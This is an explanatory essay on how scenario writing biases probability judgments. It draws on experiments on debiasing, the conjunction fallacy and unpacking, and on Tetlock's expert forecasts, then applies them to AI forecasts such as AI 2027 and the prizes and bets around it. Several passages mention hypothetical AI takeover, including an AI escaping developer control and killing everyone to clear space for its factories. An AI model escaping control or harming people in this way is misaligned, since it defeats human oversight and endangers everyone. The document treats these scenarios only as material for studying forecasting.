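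The evidence from experts is mixed. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just heard. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. But listing reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not make lawyers better calibrated.

### Which alternatives help

In a quiz with two options, the only alternative to an answer is its opposite, but the future usually holds more than two possibilities. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, therefore asked whether considering any plausible alternative would also reduce bias. They started from explanation bias, a well-established effect in which people who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely, even when they know the exercise is hypothetical. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working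 through scenarios can inflate people's probability estimates in a similar way.

In the first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, whose test answers showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. The students rated the link from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none. Those who explained only why risk-takers might make worse firefighters gave an average rating of 5.9, and those who explained only why risk-takers might make better ones gave 10.1. Students who explained two possible links gave average ratings between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the 8.2 of students who explained nothing. Explaining why there might be no link worked as well as explaining the opposite link.

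In the second study, 548 students predicted the result of a high school football game. Explaining a narrow win and then a landslide brought predictions back close to those of students who had explained nothing, even though both explanations had the same team winning. Hirt and Markman think that a second explanation makes people realize the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, and that they then imagine further possibilities. The first study supports this, because students who explained two relationships often mentioned the third when giving reasons for their ratings.

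The third study found a limit. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in the National League East and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win the division. Most of them first explained how the Expos might win, and some then explained how another team might. The Florida Marlins, one of the other teams, were in their first season, and fans ranked them far below the rest.

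| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a Marlins win made almost no difference. Fans apparently found it so hard to make a case for the Marlins that they had no reason to take the Expos' other rivals more seriously.

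In these studies, the second explanation only removed a bias that the first had introduced, returning people to the opinion they would have had without explaining anything. That opinion could still be wrong. In the firefighter study, the students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32 between risk-taking and success, although the data contained no correlation, and the students who explained two relationships made much the same mistake. The baseball fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance but on average ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. If they thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, they had at most about 8% left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible.

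A second explanation didn't make people less confident either. In the firefighter study, students' average confidence was around 8 on a 13-point scale, regardless of how many relationships they had explained. So writing a second scenario may change a person's estimate a lot but leave them just as confident in it.

### When more alternatives backfire

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that considering many alternatives can help less than considering a few. The experiments tested for hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that they would have seen it coming. In one of the two, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed zero, two or ten ways the other side could have won, and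 said what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result.

Students who didn't know the result gave either side about a 48% chance. Those who knew the result and listed nothing gave the winner 58%, which is the usual hindsight bias. Listing two alternatives lowered this to 54%, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Listing ten raised it to 68%.

The students who had to list ten alternatives managed about nine on average and found it hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could not easily have gone the other way. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 again backfired, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own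 lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives also rated the known outcome as more likely, presumably because this made the task feel harder.

These experiments are about the past, so the effect on forecasts could be weaker. But the same theory applies to forecasts, and it implies that someone who struggles to list twelve ways a project could fail may end up as optimistic as someone who easily lists three ways it could succeed.

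The harm may come from setting a quota that people can't easily meet, rather than from looking for many alternatives. That would explain why people in the quiz experiment became better calibrated when they listed every reason they could find. They had no number to reach and could stop when they ran out, after an average of about three reasons per question, so they had no shortfall to interpret.

### Full scenarios and confidence

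A scenario is much more elaborate than a line in a table, and there is less research on how it affects people's judgment. In a literature search reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

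In a study Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share and put a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios. Schoemaker thinks scenarios work by setting one bias against another. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events alone, and it makes a well-told story more believable than it should be. If the story describes an outcome that a manager had dismissed, the manager may widen their range to include it. *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* (Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke, 2020) similarly examines how mental shortcuts can both help and hinder scenario exercises.

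Schoemaker's study had no control group, so the ranges might have widened partly because the students were thinking about the same questions for a second time. The result also concerns the width of the ranges, not their accuracy. Most people's ranges are probably too narrow, and if so, widening them helps, but a scenario can widen a range as easily by frightening people as by giving them an insight.

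Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none (the control group), and then forecast quantities such as the world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made students more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one. However, the number and type of scenarios affected their uncertainty, which the researchers measured separately through the ranges students gave.

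The two measures can give different results because a person who has read about two futures may feel better informed and also see more ways that things could go. An author who says "I feel much surer now" may be reporting how much they have learned rather than how narrow their forecast is. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the conflict with Schoemaker's result could be due to the control group or to the MBA students' greater knowledge of their topics. Neither experiment shows whether scenarios improve calibration, and nobody will be able to check the fifty-year forecasts until the 2040s.

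Presenting opposed scenarios together can also distort how people judge each one. In two experiments, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Seeing the opposing scenario changed their forecasts, although it should have made no difference because only one of the two was supposed to have happened. Two accounts written side by side may therefore each look more extreme than they would alone.

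In another experiment, participants who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past data made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They tended to focus on the scenario that matched the latest figure and use it to confirm what they already suspected. If recent sales were above average, for example, they took the best case seriously and discounted the worst.

### From confidence to decisions

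Some evidence suggests that scenarios can improve decisions even if people don't feel less confident. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. For example, an investor might accept a plan described as having a 70% chance of success but reject the same plan described as having a 30% chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and people may well think they decided wisely after completing an impressive exercise.

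*Overcoming strategic persistence* used a more objective test. Players ran a simulated business and had to change strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined different futures were more likely to switch, apparently because they came to believe in a new strategy. How much the exercise helped depended on how well they had done before. The game is much simpler than a real market, but it at least rewarded players for changing their minds at the right time.

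Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops at three American transportation agencies that wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included owners of freight companies, transportation executives and government planners. They judged each proposed investment before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and in some cases after a discussion of all the scenarios.

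The experts often changed their minds, but on the whole they became neither more nor less confident. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgments had changed by the end of the day, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. After the morning session, experts' opinions had tended to move toward what suited the scenario they had worked on. Among the judgments that changed, 63% became more favorable when the group considered the investment useful in its scenario, and 69% became less favorable when the group considered it wasteful. This is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on what was useful.

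The scenarios had the least effect where experts were most confident. At the port, experts changed 71% of their judgments after one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been completely certain about. This is the opposite of what we would expect if scenarios corrected overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that experts may discount a scenario that contradicts their view, but an expert whose view already matched the scenario would also have had no reason to change it.

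The clearest change was in the experts' investment choices. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. Before the workshop, they chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time. Afterward they chose it 50% of the time, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

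That is a reasonable response to an uncertain future, but the evidence for it is limited because the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people. There was no control group, and the workshops explicitly led participants to look for investments that would be useful in most scenarios. Any day-long discussion of that kind might have made flexibility more attractive. It will also take decades to find out whether the flexible choices were better. Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may be more likely to have the time and money for it.

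### How many alternatives, and how plausible

The experiments support considering only a few alternatives. Considering one plausible alternative was enough to undo explanation bias, while having to list ten made hindsight bias worse. Shell's eventual norm of two scenarios fits this evidence, although none of these experiments shows whether a third full scenario would help. An author who wants more should add them only while they come easily. If the next one is hard to think of, the author may not know enough about the subject and should ask someone who knows more.

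The plausibility of the scenarios matters at least as much as their number. Shell's three-miracles scenario, which managers were meant to find unbelievable, played much the same role as a Marlins win. Someone who writes an opponent's future to be unbelievable, or who can't see how it could happen, will probably finish the exercise as sure of their own view as when they began.

An author who considers only plausible alternatives will leave out real surprises. In the experiments, the effect depends on whether the person finds the alternative plausible, which can be very different from whether it is likely. The best alternative is therefore a future that the author can take seriously but would not have chosen to write about. Authors can't rely on their own imagination to find it, because what they imagine depends on what they have been reading and hearing. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased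 Scenario Planning* reports lab and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduate students first saw real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views dramatically changed how they saw the future and which scenarios they developed.

The alternative should also be a separate account. The volunteers who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it often made the second a minor comment on the first. An author can do the same by writing a rival future in which their own forecast comes true a few years late. The football study suggests that even such a variation may weaken the first story's influence, but such a variation would do little to expose the assumptions both versions share.

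Authors can check whether the exercise has improved their calibration. Before writing the second scenario, they could give 80% ranges for 20 quantities that will be public within a year, such as a company's revenue or the price of a commodity. After writing it, they could give new ranges without looking at the old ones. If they are well calibrated, about 16 of the 20 ranges in each set should contain the true value. If 10 ranges in the first set do and 15 in the second, writing the alternative has probably helped. If the count goes from 16 to all 20, the author has just made the ranges too wide.

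## Keeping a vivid story from replacing a probability

Writing a second scenario can make the first less compelling, but it can also lead an author to assign too much probability to both. People tend to think a future is likely when they can picture it easily, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

### How detail makes a story feel likelier

The probability that Russia invades Poland and the United States breaks off relations with Moscow can't be higher than the probability of the break alone, because every future with both events includes the break. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether professionals follow this rule, using 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

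One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together (these are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers). Requiring a second event more than tripled the estimate. Students in Canada made the same mistake when they put the chance of a California earthquake causing a deadly flood at 3.1%, and the chance of a deadly flood anywhere in North America at 2.2%.

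Someone who hears only about the diplomatic break has to think of causes unaided and may not find a good one. Mentioning the invasion supplies a cause, and it is then natural to consider how likely a break would be if Russia did invade, which is a much higher probability. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people start from that probability and don't adjust down far enough. If an invasion has a 1% chance and a break would follow it 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%, but a reader who has just been thinking of 40% may estimate 2%.

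No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves, and a reminder about Poland might reasonably make anyone think a break more likely. That defense doesn't apply to another of the experiments, in which 147 students estimated both what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group.

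Some details make a story seem more likely than others do. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and had students rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. In their experience, a motive or cause has this effect when it explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. Good scenario writers spend much of their time looking for such details.

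A story may make an outcome seem more likely even if it doesn't explain what caused the outcome. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election, which had not yet taken place. Students who imagined a Carter win thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford win did. Explaining the imagined result as well made no further difference, so some of what psychologists call explanation bias may come from imagination alone. In a second experiment, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but did not change their predictions of the team's record, perhaps because a bowl game is easier to picture than a number of wins.

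### Dividing an outcome into parts

Detail can also inflate estimates by splitting one outcome into several. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the specific ways an event could happen, which they call unpacking, generally raises the probability people give it.

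Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors gave a set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them were named. At Stanford, 59 hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above," and gave the last an average of 50%. The others saw a list that also named three diagnoses from "none of the above," and gave those three and the rest of the category a total of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis, one of the two original diagnoses, was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

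In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians considered a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the chance of one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others. Their average estimates were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for surviving the stay but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164%. When medical students were asked about only two outcomes, the total was 99%. One group gave him a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying there. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the possibilities spelled out for them and neglect the rest. Asking about two opposite outcomes doesn't always prevent the error, since Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both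 above and below 100%.

Unpacking sometimes improves an estimate. A doctor with the short list may have forgotten about appendicitis, and the reminder would bring the estimate closer to the truth. Similarly, a scenario that describes a route to disaster nobody had considered should raise a reader's estimate somewhat. The trouble is that describing a familiar route makes it seem more likely too.

### Tetlock's experts

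Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested what happens when experts work through sets of scenarios. Tetlock spent two decades collecting 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). He divided the forecasters into "foxes," who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty, and "hedgehogs," who interpret the world through one favorite theory. The foxes usually forecast better than the hedgehogs.

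In Tetlock's scenario exercise, some of the experts considered whether Canada would break up. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that their probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many smaller ones, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. The probabilities now added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. Econlib (2006) adds that the experts in a similar exercise about Japan's economy raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialized in the subject did worst.

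Open-mindedness probably hurt them because a fox can see how each story might come about, and a specialist fox can fill in the details. A hedgehog rejects most of the stories immediately. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found similar resistance in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject claims that history could easily have turned out differently.

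Planners who run such exercises commonly end by asking people to adjust their numbers to add up to 100%. According to Collins, this left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs. To see how the adjustment can go wrong, suppose an expert starts with a 90% chance that Canada survives and a 10% chance that it breaks up. She then reads five stories about a breakup, and each seems to deserve about 12%. With 90% still on survival, her total is 150%. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but survival now has 60% and breakup 40%. Her estimate of a breakup has quadrupled, even though the stories gave her no new evidence for one.

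The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about totals. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by only about one percentage point. If it had passed, the experts who raised their estimates might have looked right. But a total of 209% would be wrong whatever happened. These experts also had many more stories to judge than the people in the experiments where a second explanation reduced bias.

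### The arithmetic of a chain

A reader can agree that every step in a scenario is likely and still have good reason to bet against the whole story. If a scenario needs eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of getting through the first two is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. It drops to 41% after four steps and 17% after all eight, which makes the odds against the full scenario nearly five to one.

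The remaining 83% is divided among failures that each look minor, with a 20% chance that the story fails at the first step, 16% at the second, 13% at the third, and so on down to 4% at the eighth. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias people toward outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan working, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing somewhere. Someone could write a gripping account of the plan working, but an account of it failing at step five would seem arbitrary and have only an 8% chance of being right.

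This multiplication should include only the steps necessary for the outcome. The committee in *AI 2027* votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, but a 7–3 vote would have had the same result. A critic who also multiplies by the chance of that exact tally is calculating how likely the story is to come true in every detail, which hardly anyone expects of a scenario.

### Why multiplying can make a future look too unlikely

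Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for decades, has argued against both errors. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asked readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each amazing prediction. He later named the opposite mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy," in which someone divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies until the outcome looks nearly impossible. For example, Donald Trump won the Republican nomination after the statistician Nate Silver gave him about a 2% chance in 2015, which is roughly the product of six stages at 50% each.

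One cause of this mistake is that the steps are often correlated. Imagine eight developments that each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.5 multiplied by itself eight times, or 0.4%. Now suppose that they all depend on whether AI can automate AI research, which has an even chance of being possible soon. If it is possible, each development has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is now

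0.5 × 0.9⁸ + 0.5 × 0.1⁸ = 21.5%.

That is more than fifty times as high. Once the first development has happened, automation is probably possible, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 82%. Multiplying is correct if each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, as the 80% figures above did. But people struggle to fully imagine that seven surprising things have already happened, and they tend to judge the eighth as if the world were still as it is today.

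People are also reluctant to write down numbers close to 100%. If the right figure for each of eight steps is 95%, the chance of the whole chain is 66%. Someone who cautiously writes 80% for each step gets 17%. The result also depends on the number of steps, and an author can always divide one step into several. If a critic splits a step with an 80% chance into four parts and gives each part 80%, the chance of the step falls to 41%. The four parts would have to average almost 95% to keep it at 80%.

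The most important reply is that many paths can lead to the same outcome. A scenario describes one of them, so a critic who shows that this path is improbable has shown little about the others. In the invented example below, each statement covers all the futures included in the one above it.

| Statement | Chance |
|---|---|
| The leading American developer loses control of an AI system in October 2027, after a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | 0.1% |
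| The leading American developer loses control of an AI system in 2027, after deciding to ignore a warning | 1% |
| Some American developer loses control of an AI system in 2027 | 4% |
| Some developer, anywhere, loses control of an AI system by the end of 2035 | 30% |

A person could hold all four of these beliefs at once, thinking that the story in the first row is almost certainly false but that the danger it illustrates is large. So people who call *AI 2027* absurdly specific and people who say it describes a serious risk may agree about every number in such a table.

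The reply also has a weakness, because listing the paths to an outcome unpacks it, which is how Tetlock's foxes arrived at 209%. Twenty routes to catastrophe at 3% each give a 60% chance only if each figure is right and no two routes overlap. Multiplying steps tends to underestimate the probability of an outcome, while adding up paths tends to overestimate it. Authors can do both and compare the results with a direct estimate. If the three numbers are 2%, 60% and 15%, the author should find out which steps or paths account for the difference before publishing any of them.

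### A year in the title

The title *AI 2027* shows how easily a story's date can be mistaken for a forecast. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later, and they eventually added a note saying so. A story needs a date, and the most likely year is a natural choice, even if the event probably won't happen that year.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved a good deal since its publication. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated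 coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly due to AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

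The year in the title may turn out to be right, but it was still a mistake in April 2025 to read it as the date by which the group thought AGI would probably exist. Someone who knew only the story would also have missed all of these changes, because the dates in the story haven't changed. The forecasts have had failures too. The most aggressive version of the group's model, then less than three months old, had put the chance of a speedup as large as November's at under 4%. But readers can see how large that miss was, and the group could say what it had changed in response.

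### Detail where the authors are strong

Authors also tend to put the most detail into the parts of a story they know best. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science of a misaligned superintelligence and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs." Kaveh's main example is the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AI kills everyone because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks authors treat the physical world like a chessboard, where the smarter player wins and nobody needs to know how, so they overlook how long it takes to move materials around the globe.

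Uneven detail can mislead readers, because their confidence in the long, careful part may carry over to the short one. Suppose two readers both think the part about computing has a 40% chance of happening. One thinks extinction would then follow 90% of the time, which gives the whole scenario a 36% chance. The other thinks it would follow 5% of the time, which gives a 2% chance. Their disagreement is about the few vague paragraphs on extinction, and the long technical account could not resolve it.

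A vaguely described step can still be likely. "The AI finds some way to kill people" is at least as probable as any particular method, and the authors might reasonably say that they can't describe in detail what a much more intelligent system would do. A critic who shows that one method would fail has ruled out only that method. Kaveh's argument is strongest where it applies to every method, as with the claim that no operation on that scale could be prepared undetected. The authors could respond by estimating how likely extinction is once an AI has escaped control, and Kaveh could estimate the same probability.

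### Numbers to publish with the story

Authors can prevent much of this confusion, without making the scenario less vivid, by publishing a page of probabilities with it. Before they start writing, they should estimate how likely the outcome is to happen by the stated date and how likely it is not to. The medical students' answers to a question of this form added up to 99%, and the foxes were more accurate on the simple question than after working through the branches. Authors can change the first estimate if writing reveals a new fact or a possibility they had missed. Otherwise, the probabilities they give the branches should fit within it.

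The next step is to estimate a probability at every branch point, assuming the story has reached it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of percentages. An author might therefore ask, "Of 1,000 futures that reach this point, in how many does the committee vote to continue?"

The page should also state the probability left for all the futures nobody has written. The invented pair of scenarios about AI research and home insurers shows why. Among other shared assumptions, both have AI agents choosing their own experiments by March 2028 and Congress passing no legislation. Suppose a third person thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one of the shared assumptions fails. If they all hold, this person gives research a 30% chance of becoming very fast. If research does become very fast, they think the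 judge has a 60% chance of allowing claims without a human signature. Otherwise, they put that chance at 40%.

| Future in December 2028 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Very fast research, no signature needed (the fast account) | 14% |
| Very fast research, signature still needed | 10% |
| Slower research, no signature needed | 22% |
| Slower research, signature still needed (the gradual account) | 34% |
| A shared assumption fails | 20% |

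The two written accounts together cover only 48% of the probability, even ignoring their smaller details. A reader who treated them as the only choices would probably be wrong. Authors are likely to make the last row too small, as the doctors did with "none of the above." It helps to choose that row's size first and to name a few of the things it contains, such as a war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment.

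A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is one side in six, or 17%, and the evidence against it is two sides in six, or 33%. The other 50% is ignorance. If someone asks for a probability, you might say one in three, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. You would give the same answer if you had seen all six sides and found two stars.

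Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to 100%: the evidence for an event, the evidence against it, and their ignorance. The probability is the evidence for the event divided by all the evidence, for and against. A 25% chance of catastrophe could mean 25% evidence for, 75% against and no ignorance, or it could mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. An expert who gives the first answer thinks the question is nearly settled, while one who gives the second thinks almost nothing is known about it.

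Lohn shows that two groups of forecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and 25% could see equally strong evidence that it will happen. They would differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think is unknown. In that case, people looking for cruxes would waste their time arguing about the case for catastrophe. But this is a mathematical possibility, and the forecasters did not give separate numbers for the evidence for, the evidence against and the unknown. Lohn infers from their reasons that they probably differed about the evidence for catastrophe as well.

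The method has other limits, most of which Lohn acknowledges. The three numbers are as hard to estimate as a probability, and people have had less practice estimating them. Different rules for combining several experts' answers can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. A statement about ignorance is also harder to score after the event than a forecast is. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

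Scenario authors can answer the same two questions at each branch, and the answers should come from outside the story. Describing a path to an outcome can show that the outcome is feasible, which is one of the uses Tversky and Kahneman allow for scenarios. But the description isn't evidence that the outcome will happen unless it includes a measurement, a precedent or some other fact that would still count without the story.

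## Recruiting rival authors through open calls, prizes and bets

Authors who write both sides of a dispute can include only the objections they know about. To find others, they need people who disagree to spend days or weeks writing, usually in return for money, publication or a bet. Sponsors have tried this with AI futures since at least 2021. Who enters and what they write depend on who judges the entries and whether the judges reward good writing, persuasion or finding the source of a disagreement. Other people learn little from an entry unless the sponsor publishes it and explains what was useful in it.

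### The offers that came with *AI 2027*

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, it offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. The authors said they would love to bet with people who disputed a forecast.

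The $100 prize attracts fact-checkers, who needn't disagree with the scenario. The $250 prize attracts arguments aimed at the authors' existing beliefs, and only the authors can judge whether an argument has succeeded. The $2,500 prize rewards a well-made story, which may not show where the disagreement lies. The project named three older works that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, whose title doesn't suggest a skeptical author.

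There is little public record of the scenarios submitted. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed one new alternative, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and delay the explosion in AI progress into the next decade. They replied that this could happen and that such shocks were part of the reason their median date was later than 2027, so the two sides seem to have disagreed about very little. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%, but the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's story, is under 3%.

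David Abecassis, who gave the authors early ideas and feedback, also wrote an alternate branch that the project links to. Because he was a contributor rather than an opponent, his branch shows only that someone involved in the project could imagine the story going differently.

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have announced any bounty payments or said that an entry changed a forecast, and no winner appears in the titles of its 2025 posts. Critics did win some concessions. Peter Johnson complained that the project's timelines model relied on a trend so steep that it would produce AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The authors admitted they had built this part quickly and agreed to make its influence on their conclusions clearer, though they still considered the trend a real possibility.

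### Bets and comments

Two bets left a clearer record. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the project's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate, as of April 2028, than Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% confident of winning, and for the authors if they think their chance is above 11%.

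To make a bet, opponents have to agree on wording, a date and a judge, which they don't do in most arguments. But a bet shows only which side of a number each person is on, not their reasons, and bets can't cover extinction because nobody would be left to collect. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that most of the bets people offered came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. They asked instead for conditional bets about what would happen if there were one, so that two people who disagree about the date could find out whether they also disagree about the consequences.

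For AI Pathways, its pair of scenarios, the Foresight Institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on its questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. Such a prize rewards reasoning, so someone with an unusual forecast can win by explaining it well. However, a good comment on one question may be irrelevant to the larger dispute.

### Contests for good stories

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes an attempt to collect short, plausible histories of the future without offering a prize. People wrote a draft, then repeatedly asked for comments on its realism and revised it until the criticism died down. Before a two-day workshop in June 2021, AI Impacts told participants that they did not need literary talent or realistic views, and could come just to criticize.

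This is an easy way to get a first draft from someone who would never enter a contest. Revision is the weak step, because criticism can stop when the critics get tired as well as when the author has fixed the story. An author who keeps revising to satisfy the critics may also end up with a story the critics already believed. A list of the criticisms the author rejected would be more useful than the final draft for finding the real points of disagreement.

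In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, invited people to design a plausible, appealing future set in 2045 that includes AGI. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* says the aim was to challenge the overwhelmingly dystopian futures in the media. Entrants had to supply a detailed timeline, stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to a series of questions about their world, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) from CSER, a Cambridge research center whose joint team won second prize.

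The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest asked every entrant the same questions, which is a good idea because it lets readers compare the worlds. But the institute had fixed the ending, so people who think such a future is impossible had nothing to enter. Wagner put the number of submissions at about 150 in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The institute later made a podcast series about the eight winning worlds, without endorsing any of them.

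Contests for optimistic fiction have continued in 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, reports that more than 2,500 people or teams submitted optimistic science fiction trailers, and that the public could vote on the top 50 by comparing them in pairs. Such a vote measures which trailer people prefer, not which future they expect. Google's *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026) announced the winner in September. The Protopian Prize is for fiction about gradual improvement rather than perfection or collapse.

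GPU World's contest, *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, is more useful for this dispute. It offers $100,000 for stories or essays of 1,000 to 5,000 words. Entrants must assume that AI stopped becoming more capable on September 1, 2026, but kept getting faster and cheaper, so that by 2040 everyone on Earth can use a system as good as today's best. The judges, who include the novelist Neal Stephenson, read only the ten entries that pass a first screening. The winners are due to be announced in December.

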